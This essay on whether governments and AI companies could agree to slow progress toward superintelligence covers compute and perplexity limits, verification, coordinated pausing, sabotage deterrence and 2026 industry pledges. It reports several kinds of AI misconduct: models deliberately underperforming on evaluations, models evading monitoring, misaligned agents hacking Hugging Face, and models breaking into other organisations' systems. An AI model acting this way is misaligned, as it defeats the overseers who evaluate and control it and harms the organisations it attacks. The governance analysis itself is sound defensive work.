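But breaking a limit on AI could do far more harm than breaking a fishing village's rules, because the world might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence. Small penalties can work for AI only if the limits are well below the dangerous level, so that others can catch and correct a developer who crosses one. For example, a fine for a training run slightly over the limit makes sense if the danger begins at a hundred times that size.

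| Case | How visible are violations? | What does a cheater gain? | Civilian value | Parties that matter | How long did agreement take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Bomb tests visible, early work hidden | A decisive weapon | Uncertain in 1946 | Two | Failed after six months of talks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Declared sites visible, secret ones harder to find | A deterrent, but at the risk of sanctions or attack | Moderate: power and medicine | Dozens | Seven years from a UN resolution calling for it |
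| Missile limits of 1972 | Silos visible from space, number of warheads hidden | Little, once both sides can retaliate | Low, apart from space launches | Two | Two and a half years of talks |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very hard to see | A weapon that is hard to use | High: medicine and farming | Dozens | Under four years |
| Montreal Protocol | Detectable in the air, slowly | Modest profits | Moderate, with substitutes | A few dozen producers and large users | Five years of talks |
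| Limits on superintelligence | Large data centres visible, their work hidden | Possibly dominance, possibly catastrophe | Very high | Two leading states and a handful of companies | No agreement yet |

The number of parties is the most encouraging factor for AI, while the possible gain from cheating is the most worrying, because in the successful cases a cheater could usually gain only a little.

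### Is AI too different?

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that software is easy to copy. A thief who steals the plans for a bomb still needs uranium, but one who steals a trained AI model has the finished product. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to sustain when many parties can get the technology and when one party's defection tempts the others to defect.

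Zaidi and Dafoe add several differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. AI is useful across the whole economy. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the danger of losing control of AI still sounds abstract or far-fetched to many. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate against any attack, but nobody has identified a level at which better AI stops being an advantage.

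The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how civilian uses can make arms control harder. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon because it could approach satellites. The Americans regarded it as a civilian spacecraft and would not accept limits on it. Many satellites could also be turned into weapons, and neither country wanted the other to inspect all of them closely. AI has both problems, since the same system can have peaceful and military uses and the places that would need inspecting contain many other secrets.

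An agreement on superintelligence might avoid part of this difficulty because it would limit how capable a system could be, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to prove that a project was military. Baruch saw the same advantage in banning all dangerous work outside the authority. Inspectors would still need a reliable way to tell when a system was becoming too capable.

Although a model can be copied, building a more powerful one takes many advanced chips, which are scarce and hard to make. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Governments could trace chips from the factory to the data centre, somewhat as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Someone who copies an existing model still needs the chips to train its successor, although the copy may help them design that successor.

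But chips are a less durable bottleneck than uranium. A bomb will always need some kilograms of nuclear material, while better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given level of AI requires. If that number halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually affect ordinary businesses.

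Governments regulated CFCs even though private companies made them, so the fact that private companies lead AI development is less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems. DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs partly because they would also bind its competitors. An AI company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals could support a treaty for the same reason. However, DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, and nobody yet knows what an AI company would sell instead of a superintelligence.

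The hardest difference between AI and nuclear weapons to address may be that AI's value has no natural limit. This difference matters less if leaders believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. Missile limits became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that neither could win a nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI probably depends on the competing governments accepting that neither can win the race, and they would have to do so without having seen a disaster like Hiroshima.

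### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest negotiation about AI itself concerns weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. After 13 years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules for these weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the governments are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but have not promised to make it binding.

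*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The talks are held under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Autonomous weapons also lack most of the features that helped earlier treaties. A software update might be enough to let a drone attack without its human operator, so an inspector could not recognise a banned weapon by looking at it. An army that cheated could gain an advantage in the next battle. The slow progress is a reason to doubt that a treaty on superintelligence would come quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether governments would accept one, because an autonomous drone does not threaten the country that owns it the way an uncontrolled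 superintelligence would.

Countries tired of waiting could negotiate elsewhere. After the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 signed it in 1997, little more than a year later. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The treaty still saved lives, because every country that stopped laying mines made its own territory and its neighbours' safer. A ban on superintelligence would achieve far less without the United States and China, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence.

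## Could an agreement to slow down be checked and enforced?

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but parties that agreed to slow AI would have to decide what to measure. The main candidates are the compute used to train a model, the model's skill at predicting text, and its results in tests of dangerous abilities. The parties would also have to detect cheating before a dangerous system was ready, and respond in a way that made cheating unattractive.

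### Limiting compute

Outsiders can observe the compute used to train a model more easily than anything else about it, because training takes place on physical chips. Engineers measure compute in operations, each one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 H100s nearly four months. Those chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and draw tens of megawatts of power, so they are hard to hide.

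But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. The research group Epoch AI tracks this improvement using an index that combines many test results into one score. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of that year's Claude models would fall outside the definition.

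*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov also guessed that new methods get about three times as much out of each operation. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations now takes 10^26, and a limit of 2 × 10^26 would no longer block it.

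Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to know how fast the methods were improving, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Regulators could instead cap the total compute a company uses for research. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman prefers this to limits on finished models, because a developer that only stops building stronger models can still collect better algorithms and use them all when the limit ends.

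### Scoring a model's predictions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product of these probabilities is 1/16, and the square root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so it is 4, and the model does as well as guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 both times has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

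OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a yardstick that all developers could share, and published OpenAI's own scores. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives some of them. The last two columns below follow from the first, assuming natural logarithms:

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
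|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a developer more than three years at the old rate but just over five months at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit in that range.

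Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

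The two executives wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They also argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. But Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their post is therefore a proposal to negotiate that lacks most of what would make an agreement enforceable.

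### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but objected to using perplexity alone as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

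| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, according to the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Most tests are hard to cheat on because doing well takes ability, but under this limit a developer would want to do badly, which takes very little ability.

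The remaining objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites a related problem from Kaplan's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

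Comparing log-perplexity per token between companies can also mislead, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a log-perplexity of 1.39. Another company's system splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. It has predicted the whole word equally well, but its log-perplexity per token is only 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. They are probably right, since an auditor could test every model on the same secret text and divide each model's total log-perplexity by the number of characters instead of tokens.

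Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models became far more capable. A limit on perplexity would have done almost nothing to slow that progress. It would do more now that pretraining is improving quickly again, but developers could go back to relying on reinforcement learning as soon as the limit began to constrain them.

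Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These reflect the danger more directly, but outsiders can't measure any of them without access to a company's internal models. Both companies also have an interest in which measure is chosen, because whichever is nearer to the limit has to stop first.

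### Pausing when a model fails a test

Developers could instead agree to stop when they find something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, finding weaknesses in software or manipulating people.
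2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

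The third step changes the incentives. A developer that expects to pause alone if it finds dangerous abilities has a reason not to look too hard for them. If everyone pauses, an honest report puts it at much less of a disadvantage.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or pause because the law requires it. Signing an agreement could break competition law, which forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back products. A shared auditor that tests everyone's models and passes on the warnings might reduce this legal risk.

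The scheme leaves open which results should count as a failure and how similar another developer's model must be before that developer must also stop. These details matter because one failure halts the whole industry. Suppose five developers each test ten safe models a year, and 1% of those models fail by mistake. There would be about a 40% chance of at least one needless pause that year. If evaluators make the tests more lenient to avoid this, they will miss more of the dangerous models.

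The tests are also unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes one reason. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain dangerous things, but once models pass nearly every test of an ability, the tests no longer show the limit of that ability. One remedy is to test models on unsolved problems, but a model that fails to solve a famous problem in mathematics may still be good at breaking into computers.

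A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, or its developer may train it to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests training the model further on the tested task to bring out any hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. The search would work best against companies, since it assumes the records are complete.

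### Finding the chips

Whichever measure an agreement uses, inspectors have to know where the chips are. No international register yet tracks chips from the factory, and national export controls don't stop all smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000. If 140,000 chips were all as fast as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

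A server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had developed optional software for checking location. An owner with something to hide would not choose to install it, so an agreement would have to make such checks compulsory and hard to remove.

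Satellite images can show large data centres' buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors could learn more from network taps, which measure the traffic between chips. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions requires much smaller groups. Owners could also alter a data centre so that it could run models but not train them.

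Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction, because much of it consists of running a model on practice problems. A company could run the model in one data centre and train on the results in another. An inspector would therefore need to know where a data centre's output goes as well as how its chips communicate.

Developers could also prove what they had done without handing over the model. In a method Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, the developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data and code. An inspector picks a short stretch of the run, repeats it and checks that it produces the next saved copy. Inspectors can also cover a lot of hardware by checking chips at random. If 2% of a country's registered chips belong to a secret run, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though it would miss any chips that were never registered.

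*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to checking compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat all six. If each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 98% of the time. But some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested by people trying to defeat it, and a state that can tamper with the inspectors' equipment may be able to defeat several approaches at once.

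### Asking the people inside

Employees can reveal a project that no instrument would find. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. AI that automates research could therefore make secrecy easier by reducing the number of staff a project needs. And people do not decide independently if a government can punish their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years even though it employed tens of thousands of people.

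Whistleblowers are more promising within a democracy. Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees of frontier developers who blow the whistle. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties might be enough to check how an American company uses its compute, but would prefer auditors as well.

Much like privileged employees, these auditors could read internal messages, test unreleased models and see what the chips were being used for. This already happens to a limited extent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, and many companies have given it information for a report on frontier risks. Kaplan also supports placing outside auditors inside companies. But the arrangement is voluntary so far, so a company can end an audit when the results become inconvenient.

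Companies worry that auditors will carry secrets to their rivals. An AI auditor could help, because the company can wipe its memory once it has reported whether the rules were kept. Both sides would then have to trust the AI auditor, which might be misaligned or overlook what a related model was hiding.

| Method | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Export controls, optional location software | A compulsory international register |
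| Data centre inspection | Satellite images, power records | Network taps under a treaty, data centres that can't train models |
| Proof of training | Demonstrations on small models | Routine checks of frontier training |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in some places | International rewards and asylum |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary access at some companies | Permanent access that a company can't withdraw |

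Inspectors also have to detect training runs quickly. A run that takes 25,000 chips four months would take 100,000 chips one month, so an inspector who came twice a year could easily miss it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who learn of each other's progress late have less reason to trust one another.

Penalties for companies have to be large compared with what they could gain by breaking the agreement. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 billion fine costs it $500 million on average, which is too little to deter a company that spends tens of billions a year on data centres. Shutting down the training run or confiscating the chips would be a stronger deterrent and would also remove the danger. Nobody has the authority to do either to a state, so an agreement between states has to rely on what the other members are willing to do.

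### Three designs

The AI Futures Project has published a domestic plan and an international one, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang instead expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

| Design | Trigger | Limit | Enforcement |
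|---|---|---|---|
| *How to pace the US frontier* | AI that can fully automate coding | Compute for research, the age of the models that do it, or total risk | The US government, with auditors inside companies |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | As early as the leading states will agree | Similar limits, with all AI research public | Monitored data centres and mutual threats to destroy compute |
| MIRI's treaty | None, since the limits apply at once | No training run above 10^24 operations | Chip registration, inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
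| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | Whatever the rival's opponents will tolerate | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres |

### Pacing by audit

The AI Futures Project would begin strict pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. They want the government to start testing milder versions now, because nobody has run such a system before.

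The simplest measure is a pause, in which companies must devote all their compute to serving customers. A longer-lasting measure would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety work and nearly all its code. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would then be helping its competitors entirely at its own expense, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety.

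Companies would still look for ways around the rule. One might sell access to an outside firm, which could use the model to produce training data and sell the data back. The plan would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Dario Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay would matter most if AI research became very fast, since a model nine months old would then be far behind the newest one. People who doubt that progress will be that fast might accept the rule because they would expect to lose little by it.

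The AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors estimate the risk that each company creates and keep it below a ceiling, for example about 1% a month for each of three companies. Three companies at that ceiling would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The project compares its ceiling with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But in the same example it assumes, for illustration, that racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

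A ceiling on risk would reward companies for real precautions, such as withdrawing a model that tried to influence its successor's goals. But it would depend on the judgement of a few assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could demand high ones for a company it disliked. The share of compute a company uses for research is a cruder measure, but lies about it are much easier to prove.

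The domestic plan's most serious weakness is that it binds only American companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. A domestic slowdown could therefore gain about a year, and China might choose to slow down too. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

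Plan A is meant to be such an agreement. Governments would alter data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones, and developers would make all AI research public. Companies would still own huge numbers of chips, so progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is meant to stop either side from suddenly using those chips to race.

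Publishing all research is safe only if nobody outside the agreement has enough chips to exploit it. According to backslashN, Kaplan's disclosure suggests that small, unmonitored groups of chips may already be close to dangerous. A commenter concluded, more mildly, that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long. The commenter's reading seems better, since "most" models may not include the most dangerous ones. But even on that reading, the plan would provide less time, which is its main advantage.

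### A treaty to halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a MIRI draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes limits on training that would apply whether or not a dangerous ability has appeared. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, which would close much of the loophole that Kaplan found in a limit on pretraining.

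Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered, monitored facility. A cluster too small to require registration could not easily break the training limit of 10^24 operations, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform that many.

Better algorithms would still let a small group do more each year, so the treaty would also forbid research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. This ban is the treaty's most troubling part. It would affect anyone with a good idea and a computer, while a ban on large data centres affects only a few companies. Governments would have to monitor scientists to enforce the research ban, and could abuse that power. The monitoring would have to last until somebody had shown how to build a superintelligence safely.

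If the treaty didn't cover the research, it would become weaker every time someone published a more efficient method. Scher and colleagues believe their design could work technically if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states may restrain one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, or to lose control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs, and go on to open attacks on power stations or data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from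 trying to gain dominance this way.

This design needs no inspectors or consent, and attacking a data centre requires far less than a full-scale war. To keep a crisis from escalating, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear in advance how they would respond, and build data centres away from cities.

Under nuclear deterrence, however, a state retaliates against an attack that nobody can miss. With AI, a state would have to attack because of what a rival's research might soon produce. It might see the danger too late, especially if the decisive advance was an algorithm rather than a new building, or it might attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. Without an agreed limit, each side would also have to guess what the other would tolerate. If sabotage only delayed a project, the victim could resume it underground, with more reason to finish first.

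A state that expects sabotage also has a motive to hide its data centres, which makes inspection harder. Inspectors could reduce the risk of sabotage by giving a nervous government evidence that its rival was keeping to the agreed limit. But a government that fears attack may suspect the inspectors of identifying targets, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

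## What have companies and governments agreed so far?

Nobody has put any of these designs into practice. By December 2026 companies and governments had produced many calls for cooperation, several voluntary promises and a few binding laws. People give up very little by signing a call, and a company gives something up by making a promise only if it keeps it, but a government can punish a company that breaks a law. No agreement between rivals, and no law in the United States or the European Union, yet limits how capable an AI system may become.

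### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI made the boldest early promise in its 2018 charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival is careful, has suitable values and is close to AGI. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival meets these conditions. It still competes with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded.

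In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

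That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft, but said nothing about how fast they would develop them. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

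The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came closest to a limit on capabilities. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for moving them.

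The companies were supposed to publish their policies by February 2025. Four more companies had joined by August 2025, but that month METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted only 12 published policies. Anthropic's was one of them, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to follow the strictest safeguards regardless of what its rivals did.

### An offer with conditions

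Four months later Anthropic made a conditional offer. On 4 June 2026 it published a report titled *When AI builds itself*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the industry might be approaching AI that could design its own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* gives some of their evidence. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

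Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They expected Anthropic to do so if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and everyone could verify it. As Felstead recounts, they thought a credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would decide.

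In making this offer, Anthropic is acting like a player in a stag hunt, who holds back if confident that the others will too. The offer is useful because rivals can learn something about Anthropic's preferences from it. But it required nothing of Anthropic in June, since nobody could yet verify a pause. Clark and Favaro gave few specifics about how to verify one, beyond citing the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model.

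### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of several frontier AI developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance too fast for people to understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

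The statement calls for a way to slow AI development, but none of its signatories agreed to use it. The statement also doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown, how long one should last or how large it should be.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that evening. It had 1,134 names, including 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62, which leaves 18 from everywhere else. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

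An unusual number of senior people signed the statement. Fortune (2026) lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Amodei was the only chief executive of a leading developer among the prominent names at the top of the list. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

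Mowshowitz also quotes an estimate that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The list therefore doesn't show what most employees think, but it does suggest that influential people at rival companies see the same danger and know that their counterparts see it too. This shared knowledge matters in games where each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, such as the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, most of these people don't decide how fast their companies go.

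Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft about the chance that AI destroys civilisation. Mowshowitz would also have preferred stronger wording, but thought the statement was about as strong as it could be while attracting so many important signatures. If that is right, there was much less agreement in July on slowing down than on preparing to slow down.

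But the mood was changing quickly. A week before the statement, people learned that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. Two days after the statement, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had mentioned discussing the "need" to slow AI down.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping build its own successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

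Amodei thought that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
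2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and in November METR reported that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Rivals would need this kind of information about one another to trust an agreement on speed, and they rarely get it. But evaluators alone don't slow AI development, and Amodei didn't give a number for the limits in the second step.

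*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Their replies suggested that the heads of three competing companies might accept some kind of pacing. The first test of this came less than three weeks later, when all three companies signed a joint document at the White House.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

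1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep the model from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

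Companies had recent failures to learn from. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The fourth layer could help by bringing such warnings to the directors, if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

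The accord contains no penalties and no limit on capabilities or speed. An auditor could truthfully report that every control was working even if the model was too dangerous to train. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

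The signatories and the government disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which gives xAI and Meta a place in discussions that OpenAI and Anthropic had dominated in July. The companies could use those meetings to negotiate limits, but the accord does not oblige anyone to discuss them.

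### Paris and the United Nations

Governments outside the United States tried to involve more countries and companies. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

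The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement to slow down would probably fail if the United States, China or Google stayed out. Shared alerts could still be useful, but a developer that receives one doesn't have to stop work on similar models. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would require it to stop.

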